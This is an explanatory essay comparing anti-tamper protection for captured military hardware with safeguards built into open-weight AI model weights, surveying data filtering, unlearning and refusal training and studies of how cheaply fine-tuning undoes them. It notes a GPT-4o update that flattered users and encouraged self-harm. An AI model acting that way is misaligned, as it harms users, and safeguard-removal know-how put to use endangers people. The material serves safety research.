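# Anti-tamper protection for captured military hardware and for released AI model weights

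## What an opponent gains from a captured weapon or a published model

Anti-tamper protection is engineering meant to prevent or delay an opponent from exploiting critical technology in a system the opponent already holds. Exploiting it means learning from captured equipment in order to counter, copy or alter it. The term "anti-tamper" comes from the US armed forces, whose equipment reaches other hands through battle losses, accidents and sales to allies. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a related problem. Some publish their models as files that anyone can download, run and change, and they want certain safeguards in those files to withstand attempts to remove them.

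The public evidence is mostly American, and there is little on the military side. Huber and Scott (1999), in *The Role and Nature of Anti-Tamper Techniques in U.S. Defense Acquisition*, attribute this scarcity to the US policy of acknowledging that weapons contain anti-tamper techniques but disclosing no details, because knowing how a protection works helps an opponent defeat it. Older cases are easier to follow.

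### The Fokker synchroniser

In 1915 the best place for a machine gun on a single-seat aircraft was directly in front of the pilot, who could then aim by pointing the aircraft and could reach the gun to clear a jam. The propeller was in the line of fire, so a synchroniser was needed to time the shots to miss the blades. A cam turning with the propeller sent impulses to the gun, and each impulse fired one shot when no blade was in front of the muzzle. Williams, in *Synchronisation systems*, dates the first aircraft with such a gear to May 1915. It came from the German factory of the Dutch designer Anthony Fokker, and Williams thinks an employee, Heinrich Lübbe, probably designed the gear.

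The Germans protected the gear by ordering pilots not to fly it across enemy lines, in case the Allies captured it, according to the Military Aviation Museum. Almost a year of German dominance in the air followed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bullets Between the Blades* (2008). In January 1916 the British command ordered that three other aircraft escort every reconnaissance plane.

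The secrecy ended within three days that April. According to Bobek's *Monoplan de chasse allemand*, an inexperienced pilot delivering a brand-new Fokker to his unit on 8 April strayed over the front and landed it undamaged on a British airfield. On 10 April a second came down in French territory. A French crew overturned their own aircraft trying to land beside it to stop the pilot from setting it on fire, but soldiers on the ground reached him in time.

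The Allies gained less from the captured Fokkers than is usually claimed. In comparison tests, the British found the Fokker inferior to a Morane monoplane on every measure, which helped morale a good deal. Williams records that the French copied the synchroniser gear, adapted it to the Vickers gun and had it in service by the summer. The British did not need to copy it. Vickers had applied for a patent on its own gear in January, before the Allies captured any Fokker with a synchroniser, and the system Britain finally made standard used a different principle, sending pulses through liquid-filled pipes. The basic idea was never secret either. The French designer Raymond Saulnier had patented a synchroniser in April 1914, and a German aviation magazine had printed another inventor's patent in full that September. The Germans did have a gear that worked on a real gun in a real aircraft, and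 that was worth hiding for a while.

Earlier, in April 1915, the Germans had captured the aircraft of the French pilot Roland Garros, which had steel wedges on the propeller to deflect any bullet that struck a blade. German technicians tested a copy of the device with their own ammunition, and the harder bullets broke the propeller. They learned from the tests that the bullets must not touch the blades at all. According to Bobek, Fokker's team had by then been working on a synchroniser for about six months, so the capture gave them urgency and a customer more than a design.

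### What the US military tries to prevent

The Department of Defense directive *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015, amended 2020) is the main public statement of American policy. It defines anti-tamper as "systems engineering activities intended to prevent or delay exploitation" of critical program information, both in the weapons US forces use and in the versions sold abroad.

Critical program information is the Department of Defense's term for the parts of a system whose compromise would mean losing a military advantage. The 2008 definition, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting “Critical Program Information” Within DoD*, covers elements whose loss could make a weapon less effective, shorten its useful life in combat, or let an adversary defeat or copy it. The department's instruction *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015) has since replaced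 that wording. A preliminary definition in conference slides from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA, 2023) gives software algorithms and specific pieces of hardware as examples, and includes those in training and maintenance equipment.

The directive sets anti-tamper three aims: to impede the development of countermeasures, the unintended transfer of technology, and the alteration of a system.

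Huber and Scott illustrate the first with an invented scenario. An uncrewed combat aircraft suffers engine failure deep in enemy territory, and an air-to-air missile lies intact beside the wreck. The missile can overcome the enemy's jamming only because of algorithms stored in its processor. If the enemy's engineers can extract them, they can update their jammers to defeat the missile, and every other missile of that type becomes less effective, even though those missiles never left American hands.

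In technology transfer, the opponent wants the capability for itself and may not care about defeating the original. The Soviet Union, for example, copied the American AIM-9 missile, and NATO called the copy the "Atoll".

The public evidence for alteration is weaker. Cain's master's thesis, *Anti-Tamper Technology* (2013), repeats a press report that hidden code in exported equipment can prevent its use after a hostile change of regime, and a contractor's remark that US officials do not want buyers to deactivate such locks. This evidence is second-hand and does not establish that any particular weapon contains such a lock. It does illustrate the aim of alteration, in which a buyer who lawfully holds the equipment and knows how to operate it wants it to do something the seller has ruled out. Alteration is the aim closest to the problem of published AI models, but Huber and Scott did not include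 it in their 1999 list of threats, which covered exploiting a technology to defeat it, to improve on it and to transfer it.

### What a developer publishes

A language model is a very long calculation. It takes in text as numbers, multiplies and adds them using billions of stored values, and produces a probability for each possible next word or fragment of a word. Those stored values are the model's weights. Nobody writes them by hand. Developers start from random values, run a passage of text through the calculation, measure how badly it predicted what came next, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

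new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error for that weight)

Developers set a model's weights by training it on trillions of words and word fragments. Everything the finished model can do, in chemistry or French grammar for example, depends on these weights, but a person reading through them would find only numbers. People usually find out what a model has learned by running it and asking it questions.

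Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and users send questions and receive answers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, one of each kind. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made the closed model GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month when the paper was written. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but existing copies would still work.

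Publishing a model's weights also weakens many of the usual safeguards. Developers of closed models filter dangerous questions and answers, check who their customers are, and watch for misuse. A developer can ship filters with published weights, but anyone running the model can easily switch them off, and nobody sees how most copies are used. Protections therefore have to be built into the weights themselves to survive publication.

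The new holder can, however, change the weights. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It can use the same rule as the original training, but it starts from the published values instead of random ones. Much fine-tuning is harmless, and it is a large part of why people want open models. A law firm, for example, might fine-tune one to draft in its house style. The same procedure can teach a model to stop refusing requests. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning without harmful intent can bring out harmful behaviour in models that were fairly safe when released.

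Developers have three main ways to build protection into a model's weights. Data filtering removes dangerous material from the text before training, so that the model never learns it. Unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge the model has already acquired. A refusal safeguard is training that makes a finished model decline harmful requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in place.

Suppose a user asks three models how to make a pathogen more dangerous. One has a refusal safeguard, one has undergone unlearning to remove the relevant knowledge, and one was trained on data filtered to exclude it. If the protections work, none of the models gives useful help, and the user may not be able to tell from the answers alone which protection each one has. The difference matters when someone fine-tunes them. A fine-tuner can overcome the refusal safeguard just by making the model willing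 to answer, but must supply the missing knowledge if unlearning or filtering has succeeded. Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to remove or substantially change once a model has absorbed it, so apparent unlearning may leave something to recover. This is a main reason for the interest in filtering, which has worked for some subjects and not for others.

### A secret and a restriction

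Someone who holds a captured missile or a downloaded model can work on it unsupervised, for as long as the work takes and with any tools they choose. The owner cannot challenge them, as a guard could, or cut off their access, as a bank can by freezing an account when it sees odd behaviour. Huber and Scott conclude that the military must in most cases assume an opponent has compromised any weapon it lost, because crash damage does not reliably prevent this.

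Someone with a downloaded model has one advantage over an engineer with a single captured missile. The engineer can ruin the missile with a wrong cut, while the model's holder can spoil a copy and go back to the original file as often as they like.

The military mostly tries to keep opponents from learning secrets by studying captured hardware, while model developers mostly try to keep people from removing the restrictions on a released model.

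If a missile seeker, the part that finds and follows the target, relies on secret software to resist jamming, an opponent who captures one will want to learn how that software works. The opponent's engineers can take the seeker apart, because they do not need it to work afterwards. They need to read the software only once, because what they learn applies to every seeker of that type and cannot be taken back. Making the software unreadable is therefore a sensible defence. So is destroying it when someone tampers with the seeker, since the owner has already lost the use of that missile.

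The weights of a published model are public, as the developer intended, so there is nothing to gain by coating or scrambling the file. If the model refuses some requests, an opponent wants to make it comply while keeping it working well. An attack that removes the refusals but leaves the model producing nonsense has failed. Tamper resistance for models therefore means how much effort it takes to defeat a protection while keeping the protected model useful. The people harmed are also different. An enemy who reads a captured seeker's software harms the armed force that owns the other seekers, whereas someone who removes a model's refusals leaves the developer's own copy unaffected and endangers the people whom the altered copy could be used to harm.

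The distinction is not exact. The export lock in Cain's thesis is a restriction, and its owner would worry about a buyer removing it much as a model developer does. Conversely, a model that refuses to explain something may still contain the explanation, encoded in weights that nobody can simply read. The refusal then protects a secret by withholding the answer, although it does not conceal the weights that produce it. Unlearning and data filtering are attempts to leave the holder with no secret to extract. For most of what follows, the practical test is whether a full description of the object would satisfy the opponent or whether the opponent needs the object to behave differently. A description would satisfy the enemy who has the seeker, but the holder of an open model has had one since release and needs a change in the model's behavior.

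### Who the opponent is

The hardest opponent to protect military equipment against is a state with laboratories, specialists and a strong reason to spend money on one object. Huber and Scott describe programme offices consulting experts in exploitation to work out who might want a given technology, who could get at it, and how. Friendly governments also count as possible opponents, since the Department of Defense applies its directive to foreign military sales and to gifts of surplus equipment. A customer can study its lawful copy in peacetime, and the friendly government that bought it can be replaced by a hostile one.

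An open model's opponents can include individual users. Some are skilled enough to fine-tune a model themselves, but many need no skill because others have already posted modified versions. Casper and colleagues cite findings that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that some people have tuned text models specifically for malicious tasks. A state that learns the secret of a captured missile seeker has every reason to keep it to itself, but a person who strips the safeguards from a model can publish the stripped version. The safeguards therefore have to resist the most capable person willing to share the result.

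Anti-tamper protection does not address every opponent. It protects the finished weapon, while older security rules guard information during development, such as design drawings that a spy might steal from a factory. Similarly, protecting released AI weights cannot stop an organisation that has the data, computing power and staff to train a comparable model from scratch without the safeguard.

The military has no equally broad exclusion. A state that can build its own excellent missile has little need to copy the American one, so protection against technology transfer matters less in its case. However, that state would still want to know how to jam the American missile.

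## Deciding what to protect, and what protection costs

An opponent who captured a missile would learn little from most of its many parts. Protecting every part is not feasible, so the US armed forces first decide which ones matter. That decision largely determines the cost of protection, and the Department of Defense has struggled to make it consistently.

### Who makes the decision

In February 1999 the under secretary of defense in charge of buying weapons directed the military services to use anti-tamper techniques. The manager of each weapon programme had to apply them, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2004), an audit by the agency that examines federal spending for Congress. In 2001 the Defense Department put the Air Force in charge of the overall policy. At the time of the audit, the Air Force office responsible had two full-time staff and about $8 million a year.

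The 2015 directive cancelled the 1999 and 2001 memoranda but kept the Air Force in that role. It also requires the heads of the services and defence agencies to plan, budget for and test protection on their own weapons, and to have people outside each programme evaluate the protection. The Department of Defense last amended the directive in December 2020, when it moved responsibility for it to the under secretary for research and engineering.

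The department has been working on a revision. Woods (2022), then its director of systems security engineering and anti-tamper, said in *Critical Program Information Identification*, presented at an industry conference, that an update would clarify who is responsible when an opponent can physically access the equipment. The December 2020 amendment is still the latest version on the public list of directives from the department, now also called the Department of War (DoW). That list has entries up to June 2026. A separate DoW list, with entries up to September 2026, shows no change since 2020 to the companion instruction on identifying critical program information.

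### From a list of parts to a plan

The Defense Acquisition University (DAU) trains the people who buy American weapons, and its *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment* describes the process they should follow. Huber and Scott's hypothetical missile, which resists jamming only because of its software, is a convenient example.

Engineers start by dividing the missile into the smallest elements they can distinguish at that stage of the design. They look for any element whose performance passes the level that the department believes gives US forces an advantage. They also search a database on the department's secret network to see whether another programme has already marked something similar as critical. The anti-jamming software would probably qualify as critical, but an unmodified commercial processor would not. The target's coordinates may well be secret, but they would not qualify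 either, because other security rules cover them.

The programme office then assesses the risk to each critical element by combining three factors: the consequence of compromise, exposure and threat. The consequence is the damage to US military advantage and the time and resources needed to regain it. Exposure is the likelihood that an adversary will obtain the weapon. The Defense Intelligence Agency assesses the threat, which is an adversary's interest and skill in getting at the critical element. For the missile, the consequence would be severe if replacing the software took years, but much smaller if engineers could update every missile within weeks.

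DAU tells programmes to assume by default that a weapon will face the highest level of exposure, that of a weapon sold abroad. A manager therefore cannot justify weak protection just by expecting the weapon to stay in American hands. DAU leaves the detailed criteria to guidelines that staff must request, so outsiders cannot see how much weight each factor carries.

Next the office chooses its techniques. Huber and Scott treat protection as a requirement to balance against cost, schedule and performance. In one of their examples, a programme with a $50 million development budget could spend $10 million on five years of protection, which works out to $2 million a year. They question whether that is wise. If the same technique gave a larger programme ten years, each year would cost $1 million and the total would take a smaller share of the budget. They also consider a custom military chip that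 commercial chips will overtake within three to five years. Spending heavily to protect it would make little sense because its advantage would soon disappear.

The office records its choices in an anti-tamper plan. Under the Department of Defense directive, the plan covers what is critical, how much protection it needs, which techniques the programme will use, how evaluators will test them and, where relevant, how the programme will manage its cryptographic keys. According to *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification Update* (Woods, 2023), programmes write concept, initial and final versions of the plan as the design matures.

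Experts then review the finished design and report how effective the protection is and what risk remains. The programme uses their report to decide whether to accept that risk, so a weapon can enter service with weaknesses that its managers know about. The office must repeat the assessment throughout the weapon's life, and can take an element off the list if, for example, commercial technology has caught up.

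### Disagreements over what is critical

For its 2004 audit, GAO interviewed officials from 17 programmes, 12 of which reported having critical technologies, and studied six in depth. One manager had listed 400 critical technologies in a single system, which an intelligence agency cut to about 50. Another manager had called an entire system one critical technology, and the agency identified about 15 within it. An engineer using the first manager's list would have protected hundreds of items that did not need it, while one using the second's would not have known which parts to protect.

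Some managers missed critical technology. One said a weapon needed no anti-tamper protection because it had no classified critical technologies, although the policy also covers unclassified technology. That programme office estimated that US forces had already lost 30 of the systems in military operations, and the department had reported that opponents were trying to reverse-engineer the technology. Two other managers said their systems contained nothing critical, until a committee that reviews exports of stealth technology told them to reconsider.

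An intelligence official also told GAO that two services were using the same critical technology, but only one had identified it as critical and protected it. An opponent who studied the other service's system might have learned enough to compromise both, and the first service's spending on protection would then have achieved very little. Both services eventually protected the technology, but the official said the same thing could happen again. No organisation could see what every programme had decided, so such mismatches were hard to notice.

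GAO's follow-up audit, *Defense Acquisitions* (2008), drew on interviews with 14 programme offices. Seven were considering or using anti-tamper protection, and GAO asked them a structured set of questions. It chose the other seven because they were not on the department's lists of such programmes.

The mismatches had continued. One office had identified critical program information in its system, but a similar system in another service had none on record and no plans for protection. The services also defined the term differently. The Army counted only state-of-the-art technologies, the Navy applied the term to software and classed hardware as "critical technologies", and one joint programme included companies' proprietary information.

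Managers had trouble with the later steps too. Some received conflicting intelligence reports, typically about a foreign country's ability to reverse-engineer equipment. One office waited six to nine months for a threat assessment. Four of five programmes with experience of choosing techniques had difficulty working out how much protection was enough. The Missile Defense Agency had developed a model to help them decide, but the services and the Air Force's anti-tamper office considered it too long and complex to use.

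Both audits are small and old, and in 2008 GAO did not assess whether the programmes had enough protection. But at least some of the confusion has lasted. In 2022 Woods presented a complaint from the defence industry that identification was "often not accurate, consistent, or repeatable". A year later Woods reported that more than 100 official documents used the term "critical program information", with several different definitions.

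The department has tried to deal with the mismatches. In 2008 the Navy was building a database of critical information for all the services, but the Air Force and the Missile Defense Agency were not contributing. DAU now says every programme must enter its critical information in a shared database, and programmes with similar technology must agree on how far to reduce the risk. There is no public evidence on how much more consistent the decisions have become.

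### What protection costs

Programme managers had a financial reason not to identify technologies as critical, because most received no separate money to protect them and they also had to keep their programmes on budget and on time. The following estimates come from GAO's 2004 audit.

| Programme | Cost of protection | Delay or other effect |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade that included a receiver | $31 million, adding 10 percent to total unit cost | Officials feared that one service might buy fewer units |
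| Programme without enough money for protection | $56 million, a 10 percent budget increase | Work on protection waited for separate funding |
| Programme with a modified contract | $12.5 million, plus perhaps $3,372 for each later unit | Contributed to a six-month delay |
| Programme with two critical technologies | $87 million, about half of it for testing | Might take five years; would go ahead only if the system was approved for export |
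| International programme | No estimate yet | 60 days waiting for the contractor's estimate |

These figures do not show what protection typically costs, because the department had not collected cost data systematically and officials found it hard to separate protection from other development and production costs. A low price can also mean less protection. The contractor on the $12.5 million contract had first estimated $35 million, but the programme office did not approve all the techniques the contractor suggested.

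The protection techniques themselves caused some of the trouble. On one programme, the team applying a protective coating did not coordinate with the teams working on the rest of the system. Nobody discovered until just before production that the coating made the system malfunction, and the programme office needed a waiver to run an early test without it.

Another office could not copy the techniques of a similar programme, so it tried a general-purpose coating. That also made the system malfunction. The office asked a national laboratory for help, but the laboratory's solution melted key components. The contractor eventually developed a new coating and other protections that worked. A third programme needed a technique for miniaturised parts that was running four years late. In the meantime, it relied on US personnel to keep the equipment in a locked room when it was abroad.

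These cases help to explain why protection costs more once the design is fixed. Early on, engineers can leave space for a coating, choose components that tolerate it and test everything together. If they add the coating later, they may have to replace working components, repeat tests the system has passed and change how the factory builds it. Several of the programmes with significant cost increases or delays had started work on protection during or after development. GAO's 2008 audit added that an office that chooses too little protection at first may have to retrofit more, which can raise the weapon's cost and harm its performance.

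Programmes already under way could sometimes avoid the expense. Guidelines from 2000 exempted programmes beyond the design phase unless the official overseeing them decided otherwise. One programme had only just been approved to begin development when the 1999 policy came out, but its officials thought it was already too late to add protection and obtained an interim waiver.

Under current guidance, planning should start earlier, but the conflict of interest remains. The Department of Defense's *DoD Technology and Program Protection Guidebook* (2022) makes the programme manager responsible both for providing enough staff and money for protection and for managing its effect on cost and schedule.

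### Who decides for an AI model

A company that trains an AI model is in much the same position as a programme manager, because it decides which of the model's abilities are dangerous and pays for any protection. Since 2023 several companies have voluntarily published policies, often called frontier safety frameworks, on how they will handle severe risks from their most advanced models. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has compared 12 of these policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and NVIDIA. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, last updated in December 2025, identifies the capability threshold as one common element. This is a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and the developer would need new safeguards.

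According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most companies' frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that can act by themselves. In 2025 several developers added harmful manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), and a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help.

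Only a minority of frameworks also cover child sexual exploitation. This gap is notable for open-weight models because people often use modified image generators to make abuse images. Companies may have other rules against such exploitation, but the frameworks mainly address catastrophes that more advanced models might make possible.

There is less agreement about where to set the thresholds, and many of them depend on judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the thresholds Anthropic was using at the time. A model would cross the threshold for weapons of mass destruction if it could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such weapons. Two evaluators could watch the same tests and disagree about whether the help was significant, much as the manager and the intelligence agency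 disagreed about the 400 technologies.

The study gave Anthropic 25 percent for defining its thresholds numerically. Only one threshold, for a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, had a fairly precise numerical definition, and Anthropic had not said how it would measure that acceleration. Numerical thresholds would let an outsider check whether a model had crossed them, though someone would still have to choose a test that reflects the real danger.

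The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that frameworks also differ in how often developers test their models and in how much margin they leave between a test result and a threshold. If a model reaches a threshold, some developers include deleting its weights among their possible responses, while others go no further than pausing development. Neither response would affect copies already downloaded, so the developer of an open-weight model has to apply the thresholds before release. The developer also has no reason to estimate exposure, as a weapon programme does, because publication makes the model available to everyone.

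Deciding late is also expensive for AI developers. If testing a finished model reveals a dangerous ability, filtering the training data would require training the model again. Otherwise, the developer has to rely on unlearning or a refusal safeguard, or keep the weights private. To use filtering without retraining, a developer has to predict which abilities will be dangerous before it has a model to test.

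Outsiders compare developers' choices mainly by reading their published policies. That can reveal different definitions, as GAO found among the services, but not whether two developers would reach the same verdict on the same model. METR has gone further with one company, Anthropic, by publishing reviews in 2026 of the company's own reports on the risks of sabotage and of automated research. However, METR cannot order a developer to reconsider, whereas the stealth committee ordered the two programme managers to do so.

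The comparison also leaves out many developers, and none of its 12 policies comes from a Chinese company, although Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish widely used open-weight models. This omission matters for the same reason it mattered that only one service protected a technology. If one developer removes dangerous biological knowledge from its model and another publishes an equally capable model with that knowledge intact, anyone who wants the knowledge can download the second model.

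## Leaving the capability out: export versions and filtered training data

A weapons programme or an AI developer can leave a capability it considers critical out of whatever it sells or publishes. If an aircraft has no long-range radar, the buyer's engineers cannot switch one on. They have to buy or build one and make it work in the aircraft.

A capability is absent if the object lacks the parts that provide it, and disabled if the parts are there but something stops them from working. Restoring an absent capability requires bringing in the missing parts from outside. For example, the owner of a car built without seat heaters would have to install them. If the car has heaters that work only after the owner pays a fee, the capability is disabled, and an owner who defeats the payment check gets warm seats without new parts.

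A refusal safeguard disables a capability the AI model has, while data filtering aims to keep the model from learning it. Researchers cannot confirm that a capability is absent by inspecting the weights, so they judge by how much further training the model needs before it shows the capability. If a little training is enough, the model probably had the capability already.

### Export versions

The Soviet Union sold many of its allies weaker versions of its own weapons. Viktor Suvorov, a Soviet intelligence officer who defected to Britain in 1978, called them "monkey models" in *Inside the Soviet Army* (1982), and described them as simplified designs for wartime mass production that also went to foreign buyers. Historians dispute some of Suvorov's other claims, but the practice is not in doubt. The MiG-23MS fighter, which several Arab air forces received in the 1970s, had the type of radar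 used in the older MiG-21. It could not fire the R-23, the medium-range missile that Soviet MiG-23s carried, so its buyers could not attack aircraft beyond visual range. They could not unlock this ability because the fighter did not contain the better radar.

Egypt, one of the buyers, later fell out with Moscow and passed some of its MiG-23s to the United States. The Americans could fly them to find out how they performed, but could not learn from them how the missing radar worked.

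The armour on the US Army's newer Abrams tanks contains depleted uranium, a very dense metal, which the United States similarly leaves out of export versions such as Australia's. The buyer loses some protection, but outsiders cannot say how much because the make-up of both kinds of armour is classified.

A buyer may also get a weapon without some of the ammunition or equipment that normally goes with it. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) manages the US government's arms sales. Under DSCA's *Technology Transfer and Disclosure*, anti-tank rounds containing depleted uranium need their own approval, and if no standing authority covers the recipient, the president has to decide. Secure radios and military GPS receivers also go through separate reviews. For most countries outside NATO, wanting to operate alongside US forces is not enough to justify releasing American encryption equipment.

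The closest military parallel to data filtering is in electronic warfare. A radar warning receiver or jammer needs a library of data describing the radars it may meet, and the best American library draws on US intelligence. When a system has no certificate showing that it can protect that data, DSCA allows delivery only if the buyer uses its own data. The equipment works, but it can recognise only the radars the buyer already knows about, and the buyer must collect the intelligence itself to fill the gaps.

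The HIMARS truck-mounted launchers that the United States sent to Ukraine normally fire both guided rockets, with a range of about 80 kilometres, and a larger missile called ATACMS, which can reach about 300. In December 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing US officials, that the United States had modified Ukraine's launchers so that they could not fire ATACMS, to reduce the risk of a wider war with Russia. The change probably disabled an existing capability rather than leaving it out, although the public accounts are too vague to be sure.

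Ukraine had no ATACMS missiles at the time either, because the United States had not supplied any. The launchers had apparently been modified so that they could not fire ATACMS, which mattered only if Ukraine obtained missiles from someone else. The United States changed its policy and sent some in 2023, and Ukraine fired them that October. Either someone had reversed the modification or Ukraine used other launchers. A seller that may change its mind has a reason to prefer a lock to leaving the capability out, since removing a lock is usually much easier than rebuilding a tank's armour.

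### Filtering a model's training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data could keep a model with 6.9 billion weights from learning biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. As a safe stand-in for that knowledge, they used a public set of questions about related but fairly harmless facts.

They started from scientific papers that experts had marked as relevant to those questions. Another language model picked out technical terms in the papers that seldom appear in ordinary writing. A simple program then searched every document in the training data for those terms. About 92 percent of the documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into training.

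A word search takes little computing power but is imprecise, because many harmless documents also mention pathogens, for instance. The researchers therefore trained a small language model on about 198,000 labelled examples to estimate how likely each document caught by the search was to contain the unwanted knowledge. They removed the documents that scored above a threshold.

They tried several combinations of these steps. The strictest skipped the second check and removed everything the word search caught, which was 8.4 percent of the documents in the main part of training and 9.4 percent in a final stage that used more specialised text. A looser version added the second check in the final stage and removed 5 percent of the documents there.

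Filtering cost very little. Training the model took about 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations, and building and running the full two-step filter took 2.62 × 10²⁰:

cost of filtering = (2.62 × 10²⁰) ÷ (3.14 × 10²²) ≈ 0.8 percent of training

The researchers then trained each model from scratch on the same amount of text, 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). They tested the models' knowledge of the unwanted biology with an ordinary multiple-choice test, which shows the model four possible answers together, and a harder version, in which they measured the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the others. Guessing would score about 25 percent on either test.

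| Training data | Unwanted biology, multiple choice | Unwanted biology, answers scored separately | General ability, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word search only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word search, with second check in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the harder version of the test. They did better on multiple choice, but this may not reflect real knowledge, because the answer choices can contain clues. On the original question set, always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent. The researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, but some clues may have remained. Filtering hardly changed general ability, and models trained with the looser filter did slightly better than those trained with no filter.

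### Resistance to further training

An open-weight model also has to withstand fine-tuning by someone who wants the missing ability. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on text about the unwanted biology for up to 10,000 steps, covering about 300 million tokens. Earlier protections, which developers apply after a model's main training, had usually failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning for more than ten times as long as the protections of this kind tested in the same study.

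The researchers also fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia text unrelated to biological weapons. The filtered models' scores on the unwanted biology did not rise. A rival protection, which scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous topics, quickly stopped working after the same training. Encyclopedia text cannot teach a model specialist virology, so if this training brings the knowledge back, the model must have had it already. This is some of the best evidence that filtering keeps knowledge out of a model, whereas safeguards added later only suppress it.

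Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the protection in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing if suitable text were ready to use. O'Brien and colleagues themselves say that 10,000 steps is not very many, because anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost.

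They think assembling the text may be the main obstacle. The stand-in questions and the accompanying collection of papers cost more than $200,000 to make, according to their creators, and a collection of truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. But nobody has established how good such a collection has to be.

Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested a case where the data is easy to get. Protein language models learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, much as other language models learn from words. Biologists use them for tasks such as predicting what a mutation will do, and developers usually publish the weights. Two well-known biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, were already trained without certain viral data as a precaution.

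The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. Larger models lost more of their ability to predict viral proteins, compared with unfiltered models of the same size. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of this ability, for under $80 in the case of the largest model. Most of the relevant sequences are in public databases, so the missing data is not much of an obstacle in this case.

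### Larger and stricter tests

The test in *Deep Ignorance* was small by commercial standards. The model was less capable than other open models of its size, and it had not been trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Later studies have tried other subjects and filtering methods and compared models of different sizes, though most of those models were even smaller.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. They tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, and chose medicine because models this small have too little knowledge of weapons for a useful test. They also compared removing whole documents with removing individual words. If an article about farming contains one sentence about a disease, a document filter has to keep or remove the whole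 article, while a word filter can blank out just that sentence.

They measured the effect as wasted computing. Suppose a filtered model trained with C operations predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a smaller number, C′. Then

slowdown = C ÷ C′

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for the most thorough word-level filtering. The word-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with less than one seven-thousandth of its training. It scored close to chance on two medical exams, but its scores in subjects unrelated to medicine and biology did not suffer. The slowdown grew with model size. According to Maiwald and colleagues, a July 2026 study by Roland and colleagues found the same trend in language models with up to 5 billion weights.

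Filtering that has a large effect before tampering may still take little training to undo. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used medicine and models with up to about a billion weights. They fine-tuned each filtered model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. After document filtering, this took about 130,000 tokens for their smallest model and 100,000 for their largest, which was nine times the size. Either amount is roughly the length of a novel. Predicting papers is less demanding than answering specialist questions, which may partly explain why these figures are so far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*.

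Glarou and Jaggi then added a second step. At regular intervals during the original training, they showed the model some of the medical documents they had removed and adjusted its weights to make it worse at predicting them. Their largest model then needed about 2.1 million tokens of fine-tuning, 20 times as many as with filtering alone but still only about 0.01% of the text used in the original training.

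The studies disagree on whether larger models will be harder to restore. Rathi and Radford found that bigger models needed less fine-tuning in proportion to their original training. Maiwald and colleagues found the reverse in protein models, but they trained every size on the same amount of data, whereas Rathi and Radford gave bigger models more. All of these experiments used models much smaller than the strongest open ones, so they cannot show how hard those would be to restore.

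### Where filtering has done little

OpenAI filtered the training data of its open-weight model gpt-oss, with disappointing results. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that the company reused filters it had built for GPT-4o and also cut several biology datasets by about half. To see whether the cut had worked, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that scored about the same on general tests and whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. If halving the data had helped, gpt-oss should have done worse on biology, but it did about as well.

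This is weak evidence against withholding, because OpenAI only reduced much of the material instead of removing it entirely. If 100 documents explain a technique, removing half still leaves 50 to learn from. The two models may also have differed in other ways that affected their biology scores. The result does show that a developer can truthfully say it filtered its data and still publish a model with the ability intact. Casper and colleagues note that developers often do not disclose how much they removed, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the filtering was thorough.

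Casper and colleagues conclude from the published studies that filtering training data works best for keeping out whole fields of science or engineering. It has worked poorly on narrow scientific topics and on tendencies such as producing abusive text or going along with harmful requests.

O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic material, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that filtering works poorly for attitudes because being rude takes no special knowledge, so a model can learn it from almost any text, whereas precise technical facts appear in only a small share of documents.

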